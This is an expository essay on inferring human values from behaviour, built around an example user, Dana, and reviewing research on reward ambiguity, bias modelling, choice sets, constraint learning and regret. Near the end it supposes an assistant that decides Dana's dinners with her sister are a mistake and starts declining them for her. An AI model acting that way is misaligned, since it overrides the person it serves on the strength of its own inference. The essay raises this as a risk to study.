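The most harmless ambiguity concerns scale, which choice models fix by convention. Adding 10 to every number in Dana's reward function also usually leaves the same option highest-ranked. Tran and colleagues warn that adding a constant is safe only if it can't affect how long an activity lasts. Suppose each hour of work is worth −1 to Dana, so she finishes as fast as she can. If we add 2 to every hour, each one is worth +1, and she should prolong the work.

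A more serious kind comes from seeing someone in too few situations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Two aims that are opposites in this hand would each explain the call. She may want money, and expect to win because four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

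More evidence can remove this kind of ambiguity. If Alice also calls when she has seen that Bob's cards are weak, she is presumably after the money. In theory, someone who watched a perfectly rational person in every possible environment could work out everything about that person's values except their scale. In practice, less evidence may be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred rewards will also work in a new environment, even if they aren't fully determined.

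The last kind of ambiguity arises when we don't know what mistakes a person makes. Suppose Alice can see Bob's weak cards and calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win and have the rules backwards. If she is consistently confused, we couldn't find out which even by watching every hand she ever plays. Perfect knowledge of what a person would do resolves neither this ambiguity nor the ambiguity of scale, but this one, unlike scale, can reverse our conclusion about what the person wants.

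### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy, or complete rule of behaviour, as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. To isolate the problem of splitting the policy into these two parts, they assume that the system already knows the policy and how the environment works, so it has nothing left to learn from watching the person.

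Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. To fit Dana's policy, the proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs what she actually does. This planner reproduces her behaviour when paired with any reward function, even one that gives her a point for every teaspoon she owns. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce Dana's policy, some reward function makes it do so.

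The task is like working out two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. The first could be any number except zero, as long as the second is 12 divided by the first. If 3 × 4 is a solution, so is −3 × −4.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three solutions that they call degenerate, because they fit every policy without explaining anything about it. Take the night of (3,4), when Dana declined:

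- The **indifferent** planner always puts out her policy, and the reward function is zero everywhere. Dana declined, but she didn't care either way. She doesn't care about her sister, her job or anything else, and answers invitations by reflex.
- The **greedy** planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever Dana does and 0 to everything else. Declining was worth 1 and accepting 0, so she declined. In this story Dana never makes a mistake, because each thing she does is exactly what she wanted to do at that moment.
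- The **anti-greedy** planner picks whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever Dana does and 0 to everything else. Declining was worth −1, so she declined. Dana hates every choice she makes and unfailingly picks the worst option.

The three stories make the same predictions about Dana, including her answer to her sister, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which one it believed. If it believed the indifferent story, it would have no reason to do anything for her. If it believed the greedy story, it would never point out a mistake. If it believed the anti-greedy story, it would cancel the dinners she accepted and send her to the ones she declined.

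Few people would take these stories seriously, but any sensible account of Dana also has an opposite that fits the same record. Suppose she cares about her family and her job, and overestimates how long tasks will take. The opposite account negates all her rewards and gives her a planner that negates them again before it starts planning. This second Dana wishes her family ill and wants to fail at work, but she is so wrong about how to get what she wants that she does everything the first Dana does, including misjudging the same deadlines.

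### How much a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that can't identify Dana's reward function has no cautious way of acting that would be tolerable whatever she wants. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 using regret, the difference between the best result a person could have had and the result they actually get. Whatever a system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

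Suppose Dana receives one invitation, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the assistant accepts on her behalf with probability *q*. If going out is worth 1 to her and staying in −1, her expected regret is 2 × (1 − *q*). If those values are reversed, it is 2 × *q*. At least one of these is always 1 or more, out of a maximum possible regret of 2, so the assistant minimises its worst-case expected regret by tossing a coin.

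Everitt and colleagues studied systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of what the person would ideally do. In the published reviews of their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), from the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer thought this step added little. The bound also has a practical weakness, since it treats every reward function as possible, including the one about teaspoons. People who hear the argument usually reply that some explanations are too contrived to consider. The more original part of the paper is about whether a preference for simplicity can provide a rule for excluding them.

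### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Solomonoff did. One would expect the degenerate stories to do badly on this measure, since they look like tricks. The argument that they do well has three steps:

1. Given any planner and reward function that fit Dana, a program can get her policy by applying one to the other. That takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
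2. Given her policy, a program can build each of the degenerate pairs with very little extra code. For the greedy story, it only has to add "give 1 to whatever the policy does" and "pick the highest".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

Suppose Dana's policy takes a million bits to write down and each of the short additions takes at most 100. Then every pair that fits her takes at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. An account that a thoughtful friend would recognise has to include the same million bits of behaviour and also specify which parts of it are mistakes. If that takes 50 bits more than the greedy pair, a simplicity prior makes the friend's account about a quadrillion times less probable, and nothing Dana does can change those odds.

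The reversed twin does equally well on this measure. It differs from the friend's account by two minus signs, which hardly lengthen a program.

How firm these conclusions are varies a good deal:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs fit any policy | Proved |
| Every way of acting risks at least half the worst regret | Proved |
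| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The reversed twin is about as simple as the original | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A sensible account is clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

A language counts as reasonable if it can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest of several numbers. Some such condition is necessary because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, somebody could design a language in which the true account of a person is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. Simplicity would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. They leave it to intuition how brief the expressions must be. The NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted draft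 set no limit, and that a generous one would let a vast number of pairs count as "among the simplest".

The main evidence offered for the conjecture in the last row is how much detail an account of human error needs. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An account of a person has to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about a famous gambling puzzle, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. An account that settles such matters therefore contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. The reviewer found the conjecture poorly supported in the draft but was convinced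 by the reply.

The conjecture may still be wrong. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything Dana does is to describe what she cares about and how she goes wrong. The sensible account would then be roughly as simple as the degenerate ones, and a simplicity prior would no longer count against it. But the prior wouldn't favour it over them, or over the reversed account, which gives Dana the opposite values. For an assistant, that would be almost as bad as a prior that counted against the sensible account.

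Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. A speed prior, which favours fast programs, would penalise the greedy story because its program consults Dana's policy once for each action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a small shortcut removes most of that delay. The indifferent story is not slow to compute. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which Dana is indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

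P4 is therefore false as it stands. A full record of a person's actions, options and circumstances doesn't determine their values, even when combined with a general preference for simple explanations. A weaker premise, in which the system also starts with some assumption about how the person's values lead to actions, could still be true.

### People agree about many mistakes

People don't seem to find it hard to infer someone's values from their behaviour. If Dana walks to a café that has already closed, nobody who sees her concludes that she likes locked doors. Different observers also tend to agree about what a person values, which would be strange if the problem were impossible in theory.

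Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this routinely, but reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If observers agree, they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation or a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as acting sensibly. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the theorem, but it does improve the practical outlook, since a system might be able to use the same assumptions. The objection is strongest for obvious mistakes such as the closed café, whereas two of Dana's friends could easily disagree about whether she is wrong to stay in and work.

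### Modelling particular mistakes

One way to use shared assumptions is to specify particular human errors and include them in a program as possible explanations of behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They point out that if a model treats every cigarette a reluctant smoker has as a random slip, it may predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

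They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.4 versus 3.2). Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one once it is available immediately.

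In the main example, a person looking for lunch sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A fixed preference for either place doesn't explain this, because she would have kept walking if she preferred the café and gone to a nearer branch of the doughnut shop if she preferred a doughnut. Suppose instead that she discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the number of steps away. A doughnut is worth 8 and the café 12, and the shop is three steps from the start and the café four. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 8/4 = 2 and the café's is 12/5 = 2.4, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's value is 8 and the café's is 12/2 = 6, so she gives in.

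An observer can work backwards from what she did to what she values. If a doughnut is worth 8, the café must be worth more than 10, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 16, or she would have walked past the shop. So the lapse shows roughly how much she values the café. Evans and colleagues' program does this for many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives each combination a probability. It also models "sophisticated" people, who foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

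To check the program's inferences, the researchers compared them with those of human judges:

- They showed 120 people one of two routes, either the lapse or the detour, and told them about earlier trips on which the walker had chosen the café. The judges rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.
- Another 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds were also the program's three most probable. False beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, and simple preferences came ahead of temptation.
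- In the last test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and on a third took a detour to the café. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, while a version without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54% chose the café.

The last result is the most interesting because it separates what someone chooses most often from what she values most. But 54% of 50 people is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the human judgments are only weak evidence for the program there. The comparison also measures agreement with people's assumptions, so if those assumptions are wrong, the program has learned the same mistakes.

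The program avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by considering only a few kinds of planner. None of them always picks the worst option, so the program never has to compare the sensible account of the walker's behaviour with the reversed one. Excluding such planners is reasonable, but the researchers assumed it rather than inferring it from the walker's behaviour.

An early forum post, *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, identified the main risk of this approach: any bias missing from the list becomes part of the inferred values. If the list for Dana includes temptation but not her habit of overestimating her work, a program will conclude that she loves working. Choosing the wrong bias can be just as bad. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts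 a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that attributed this to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the harm such errors do, using simulated people whose rewards they had set. When a program treated a systematically biased person as erratic, its estimate of the person's rewards could end up less accurate than before it saw any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

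They also found, to their surprise, that a biased person's values can be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the program has the right model of the bias. Of the eight kinds of bias they tested in small random environments, seven improved inference at some strength. Dana's Monday invitation shows how this can happen. If she plans ahead, she may decline it to keep Tuesday free for her sister, and her refusal reveals little about how much she values seeing Monday's friend. If she never thinks past tonight, her answer depends only on how she weighs the friend against Monday's work.

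Knowing the bias isn't always enough, however. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally can't reveal enough about their rewards to determine what would be best for them. The café example shows a mild form of this problem. Any value between 10 and 16 explains the lapse, so if a third restaurant were worth 13, the observer couldn't say where the walker ought to eat.

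Researchers can also infer the mistakes from known rewards, as in the study of tennis players. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied simulated drivers who overlook some of what is on the road. They assumed that the drivers wanted to reach their destination without a crash. Their program recovered the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in traffic scenes taken from real recordings. In a simpler simulation, a standard method was used on a driver who ignored ice. It was based on the assumption that the driver was fully attentive, so it could only explain the driving as a liking for ice, and it fitted poorly. With enough freedom in the rewards, it would have fitted perfectly, as the greedy story always does, but the explanation would have been just as wrong.

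Banerjee and colleagues use their knowledge of what the driver wants to infer the driver's mistakes. Evans and colleagues infer what a person wants, given the kinds of mistakes that are possible. Dana's assistant starts without knowing what Dana wants or what kinds of mistakes are possible.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human errors, Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner. They simulated 12 kinds of people looking for rewards in small mazes. Some were rational, some gave in to temptation, some were over- or underconfident, and half of the kinds also acted partly at random. For each kind, the researchers trained the program on behaviour in thousands of mazes, assuming that the planner was the same in all of them.

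That assumption alone still allows the reversed twin, so the researchers added another. In one version, the program knew the rewards in some of the mazes. In another, it started from a rational planner and adjusted it to fit, which amounts to assuming that people are nearly rational. The results for walkers who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it were as follows:

| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward it could obtain for the walker | Correct predictions in new mazes |
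|---|---|---|
| The walker is rational | 86% | 60% |
| The walker is rational apart from random errors | 74% | 59% |
| Rewards are known in some mazes | 91% | 59% |
| The walker is nearly rational | 88% | 62% |
| Nothing about rewards or rationality | 3% | 71% |

The program in the last row predicted the walker's actions best but learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted, so predictive accuracy would have been a very poor way to choose between these programs. The program had found a planner and rewards that together predicted the actions well, but the rewards made no sense without that planner.

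Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, the two versions that learned the planner with some help obtained 90% and 86% of the possible reward, compared with 67% for assuming rationality and 80% for assuming random errors. So learning the mistakes helped. But the program had to use a neural network as its planner, and in some cases the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the mistakes gained. An exact calculation based on the wrong assumption that the tempted walkers were rational obtained 96%. The same calculation obtained only 9% for rational walkers who sometimes acted at random. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, systems need something between learning everything from data and relying on a fixed list of biases.

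A newer method, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), combines behaviour from several imperfect people who share the same goal. It uses an upper bound on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, instead of a description of their mistakes. It keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their bound, so including another person can remove candidates but never add any.

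In one experiment, simulated walkers crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each walker knew just one of them. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by how far the truly best route would fall short under them, so 0 is perfect. The score was 0.39 with one walker and 0.04 with 20. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored about 0.55 regardless of the number of walkers, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these walkers missed most of the shortcuts. A small language-model experiment had a similar result. The program learned from five demonstrators who each knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools, and it then ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time.

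These results show that a system can learn good behaviour from people who never display it. They don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the bounds provide information that would otherwise have to come from a known planner. Suppose we know that none of Dana's answers loses her more than 1 point. Since she declined (3,4), going out that night was worth at most 1 point more to her than staying in. If the bound were 0, she would be perfectly rational, and if it were unlimited, we would learn nothing from her refusal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

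The method is also difficult to apply to one person. Other people don't share Dana's goals, so the assistant would have to treat, for example, Dana rested and Dana tired as two imperfect demonstrators of the same values, and it would need to know how badly she chooses when tired.

### When good prediction is enough

Another NIPS reviewer objected that ambiguity in rewards is well known and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. This is right for many purposes, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. If the assistant only has to guess which invitations Dana will accept, the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy stories work equally well, and it can guess without using any of them.

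Narrow value learning means learning what someone wants within a limited task, such as sorting invitations or driving home. Ambitious value learning aims to capture a person's values well enough to guide any decision, including ones the person has never faced. Evans's research plan, described in Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, covered both. Evans proposed to test algorithms on real data, compare the results with people's own judgements, and investigate whether this approach could ever learn "the entirety of human values". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is mainly a problem for ambitious value learning, because in a narrow task a designer can often supply the missing assumption, for example that drivers don't want to crash.

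*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, explains the difference by comparing it to physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push everything around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that tries to satisfy those preferences will act differently depending on which account it uses.

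Prediction can also stop being enough when circumstances change, even if the person makes no mistakes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict about an agent in conditions the observer hasn't seen. They have AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to anyone who acts on a model of the world. Their main assumptions, which are generous, are that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best, that it is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions observed so far, and that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal.

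In their example, a medical system has learned how well two treatments work. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The system might have either of two models of how the treatments work. Both match all the data on treatments, blood pressure and outcomes:

| Good outcomes | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the patients seen so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
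| With blood pressure held fixed, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With blood pressure held fixed, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The models' predictions differ because blood pressure and recovery share hidden causes, such as a patient's general fitness, and the data don't show what happens when the drug breaks the link between them. Even an observer who knows the system's exact goal can't predict which treatment it will choose.

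The past behaviour limits treatment B's advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without it. Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range further. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the behaviour rules out nothing. The range also widens if the system pursues a goal of its own that only resembles the visible one. If the two goals match in at least 90% of the cases that look like successes, B's advantage is guaranteed to lie between −64 and +82 points.

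The assistant's offer to do some of Dana's work would change her circumstances in a similar way. Dana may also be wrong about the effects of her actions, unlike the system in the example, so the uncertainty in her case is greater.

Prediction also fails when an assistant tries to correct its user's mistakes. A reader's comment on the follow-up post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day but would rather not need it. A helpful system might treat the coffee as a lapse and help the person cut down. Another system could treat never having tried heroin as the mistake, since anyone who tried it would act as though they wanted more. Both systems could predict the person's behaviour equally well, because each combines a different set of "real" preferences with a different theory of how the person fails to act on them.

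This matters more as systems become more capable. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a system whose only goal was to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take decisions away from that person. Suppose Dana's assistant infers that she cares most about her career and accepts dinners with her sister out of guilt. It could start declining the dinners for her to correct what it takes to be her error, and nothing in her past behaviour would contradict its inference.

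## Boundary conditions: what must be fixed from outside the record

Once the temperatures along a heated metal rod stop changing, a graph of temperature against distance is a straight line. Any straight line satisfies this law, but if we keep one end at 20°C and the other at 80°C, only one line remains, and the middle of the rod must be at 50°C. Mathematicians call the two end temperatures boundary conditions because they apply at the boundary of the rod.

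Value learning has a similar problem, since many combinations of rewards and mistakes explain the same behaviour and the record doesn't determine which is correct. The comparison is loose because values have no physical boundary to measure, a condition may still leave many possible explanations, and some conditions limit what an assistant may do with its conclusions rather than the conclusions themselves.

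A boundary condition also differs from a prior. If Dana's assistant is 95% sure that her employer lets her leave whenever she likes, that is a prior, and a message about a new company rule can overturn it. If the assistant treats her freedom as a boundary condition, it sets the probability to 100%, and by Bayes' rule no message can lower it. Fixing a condition therefore makes sense when no evidence could settle the question, but is otherwise risky.

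Some assumptions that look like boundary conditions are closer to priors, because behaviour can contradict them. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. To choose among the rewards that fit, one of their methods looks for those that change least often over time. It adds a change only where no constant reward can explain the behaviour, so the record can still show that the reward was not constant. In contrast, no behaviour could contradict the assumption that an evening at home is worth exactly zero to Dana.

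### Reference points for reward

Choices show how much better one option is than another, but not how good either is. At (2,5), for example, the rule that weights work and closeness equally gives Dana a 0.82 chance of accepting, which means that going out is worth 1.5 points more to her than staying in. To turn this difference into two separate numbers, we need a reference point:

| Condition | Going out | Staying in |
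|---|---|---|
| Staying in is worth 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tossing a coin is worth 0 on average | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Dana's usual behaviour is worth 0 on average | 0.27 | −1.23 |

All three rows predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that read the numbers literally would think that evenings at home leave Dana indifferent in the first row and make her miserable in the last. Economists often set the value of doing nothing to zero, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists setting the average over all actions to zero. The choice can be natural. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story.

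A more general condition comes from van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Take any known policy, which need not be the person's own, and suppose that its average reward is zero in every situation *s*:

the sum over all actions *a* of ν(*a* | *s*) × *r*(*a*, *s*) = 0

Here ν(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the known policy takes action *a*, and *r*(*a*, *s*) is the person's reward for it. Each row of the table is an example. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function then fits the person's behaviour. The average can also be another known number, and it can differ between situations.

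The theorem covers people who choose by the logistic rule over long-run values, as in dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The observer must know how much the person discounts the future and be able to learn from data what each action leads to. The person must also have some chance of taking every action. Even then, the scale of the values is set by convention.

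The condition has to hold in every situation because rewards can otherwise shift from one evening to the next without changing the choices on record. In the earlier example, Dana could stay in on Monday to cut Tuesday's work from three hours to one. When every evening at home was worth 1.5, her chance of going out on Monday was 0.47. Suppose instead that staying in on Monday is worth only 0.5, but that on a Tuesday with one hour of work, going out and staying in are each worth one point more. Monday's loss and Tuesday's gain cancel out, so her chance of going out on Monday is still 0.47, and her choices on Tuesday are also the same.

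Now a colleague offers to do the extra work, so Tuesday will be light whatever Dana does on Monday. Her chance of going out on Monday rises to 0.82 if every evening at home is worth 1.5, and to 0.92 if the alternative account is right. Fixing the value at 1.5 in every situation rules out the alternative.

Many questions don't need a reference point. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that, if the effects of actions and the person's discounting stay the same, every reward function that fits gives the same answer about how much better one policy is than another. Even the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as its reward, which at (2,5) gives about −0.2 for going out and −1.7 for staying in. This is a softened version of the greedy story, in which Dana only ever wants what she does. It is an absurd description of her, but it still compares policies correctly and predicts what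 she would do if one of her options disappeared. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward itself matters when the effects of actions or the discounting change, or when somebody wants to interpret the numbers. An assistant that wants to know what Dana values has to interpret them.

A false reference point is hard to notice because, as Rawat and Rust warn, it gives wrong rewards even if the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The assumption that an evening at home is always worth the same to Dana is probably false, since she might spend a light evening watching a film and a busy one finishing a report. Measured outcomes are a better basis where they exist. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests measuring medical rewards relative to standard care, using records of how patients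 fared. Dana could similarly rate some of her evenings, though her ratings would have to be in the same units as the inferred rewards.

A reference point also doesn't rule out the reversed twin, the account that gives Dana the opposite values and a planner that gets everything backwards, because a policy with an average reward of zero still has an average of zero after we reverse the sign of every reward. The theorem excludes the twin only because the logistic rule already assumes that people tend to choose what they find more rewarding. If Dana doesn't choose that way, the method will still return a single, precise reward function, but it may not match her values.

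### The options Dana really had

P3, the premise that the record includes the person's options, also needs outside information. Suppose Dana's employer forbids staff to leave on nights when they have three or more hours of work due. She then had no choice about (3,2), (3,4) and (4,3), so those three refusals are not evidence about her values. In the other five answers, she accepted everyone except a near-stranger. A decision tree trained on those five would split on "closeness at least 2", and the nearest neighbour of her sister's invitation would be (2,5). Both methods predict that she would accept her sister's invitation if she were free to leave.

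Choice models show how much the picture changes. The fit in this table is the probability that a rule gives to Dana's actual answers, and the rule that ignores work has a cut-off of 1.5 on closeness:

| Rule | Fit to all eight answers | Fit to the five free answers | Chance of accepting her sister's invitation, if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counts as much as closeness | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Work counts 1.5 times as much | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
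| Work doesn't count | 0.002 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

The rule that Dana doesn't mind leaving work unfinished fits the full log worse than a coin toss, which scores 0.004. Without the forced refusals, it fits about as well as the other two rules. If all three were equally probable beforehand, leaving out those refusals raises the chance that she would accept, if free to, from 51% to 66%. That is still far from certain, because she has never had a free choice with more than two hours of work due. She now has three hours due, so the best prediction is that she will decline. An assistant scored only on predictions would have no reason to find out why she declines.

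Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a system is wrong about someone's options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

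For their experiments, the researchers simulated people who crossed small grids containing patches of lava. Each person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. The researchers then measured how much worse the robot did, by the person's own standards, than it would have done with the right set. They ran 24 trials of each kind of error:

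| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some false ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some false ones | No | 0.23 |
| Some real ones and some false ones | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the error happened to help. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, and a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7 points, account for much of the average in the bottom row. These large losses can occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot thinks were available. Suppose only two places are open when Dana goes out, a noisy restaurant and a deafening bar, and she picks the restaurant. An assistant that has never heard of the bar, and thinks two quiet cafés were open, will infer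 that she likes noise. If it also knew about the bar, her choice would no longer look like the noisiest available, and the inference would be weaker.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. That advice doesn't suit Dana's busy nights. A set that includes all the real options will contain something worse than the person's choice only if the person had at least two real options. Dana had only one, so if she would rather have gone out, an assistant that adds "go out" to her options will see her take the worse of the two every time.

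Assuming too few options also has the advantage that the person's behaviour can reveal the mistake. If the assistant assumes that Dana can't leave on busy nights and she goes out on one, the assumption was wrong. But if it wrongly assumes that she is free, every refusal will look like a preference. Tran and colleagues want models of travel choice to state explicitly which options were feasible. For Dana's assistant, that could just mean adding a third label, "had no choice", to "accepted" and "declined".

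### Inferring what was forbidden

Researchers have also tried to learn the restrictions from behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward function and work out what a person with those rewards would probably do. They then look for the restriction that would rule out as much of this expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the person did. For example, if drivers who want to save time never exceed 100 km/h on an open road, there is probably a speed limit.

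How strongly Dana's three busy-night refusals suggest a ban on leaving with three or more hours of work due depends heavily on her reward function. Such a ban would make the refusals certain. If work doesn't matter to her, that makes them about 190 times more probable than they would be without the ban. If work counts one and a half times as much as closeness, the ban makes them only 1.4 times more probable, because she would probably have declined anyway. Dana's assistant knows neither her rewards nor her constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards in settings without constraints, while constraint learning looks for constraints when the reward is known.

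Scobee and Sastry got round this by learning the reward in advance. They recorded people walking across an empty space, learned which kinds of path they preferred, and then recorded 16 volunteers after placing an obstacle in the way. The method found the obstacle, but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. Similarly, an assistant might infer a ban on all near-strangers from Dana's refusal of one. To use this method, the assistant would need records from before her employer introduced the rule. The method also never infers a ban that the person has broken, so if Dana once slipped out for a funeral, the assistant could infer only some narrower rule, not that leaving was forbidden.

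*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that is considerably more accurate in simulation. The method first learns a model of how actions change the world, then uses it to try small variations on an expert's behaviour. If a variation would have earned more reward but the expert didn't do it, the method classifies it as probably forbidden.

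They tested this in four mazes with hidden forbidden areas. They scored the result by dividing the area that was both truly forbidden and marked as forbidden by the area that was either. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method, even though the earlier method also had examples of less careful behaviour to learn from. When a simulated robot planned its routes using the inferred areas, it spent 4–9% of its time in forbidden places, compared with 14–21% under the earlier method.

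The reasoning behind the method is valid only for someone who makes no mistakes. If Dana always does the best thing open to her, and seeing her sister would have been better than staying in, then something must have stopped her. But she may instead have overestimated her work, in which case the assistant would infer a ban that doesn't exist to explain her error. Constraint learning still assumes that people are rational, even though it no longer assumes they are free. Reading Dana's contract, or asking her whether she could have left, would be far easier and more reliable than making either assumption.

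### Regret and shared judgements of error

Suppose Dana was free on the night of (3,4), stayed in, and wrote to her friend the next day that she wished she had gone. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Stuart Armstrong suggests the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. Dana's message would then be evidence against the greedy story, because on that story she did exactly what she wanted and would have no reason to regret it.

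We have to assume, as a boundary condition, that regret usually points in the right direction, because behaviour can't confirm it. The reversed twin would send the same message to the same friend, and would be as wrong about her regrets as about everything else. Making this assumption in advance excludes her.

How much we learn from regret depends on how much more often a person feels it after a mistake than after a good decision. Say the assistant thinks at first that there is a 50% chance that staying in was a mistake:

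| Person | Regret after a mistake | Regret after a good decision | Chance of a mistake if she regrets it | Chance of a mistake if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ordinary regrets | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Regrets everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never arises |
| Regrets nothing | 0% | 0% | Never arises | 50% |

Turchin and Denkenberger describe someone with "hyper-regret disorder", who regrets every choice, and point out that this regret would not be evidence of the person's preferences. The table shows the same result, but an assistant that took each regret at face value would do much worse than learn nothing, because it would conclude that the person always chooses wrongly. That is close to the anti-greedy story. The assistant might do better to compare the strength of the regrets. Somebody who is mildly sorry about every dinner she attends and wretched about every one she misses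 probably prefers to go.

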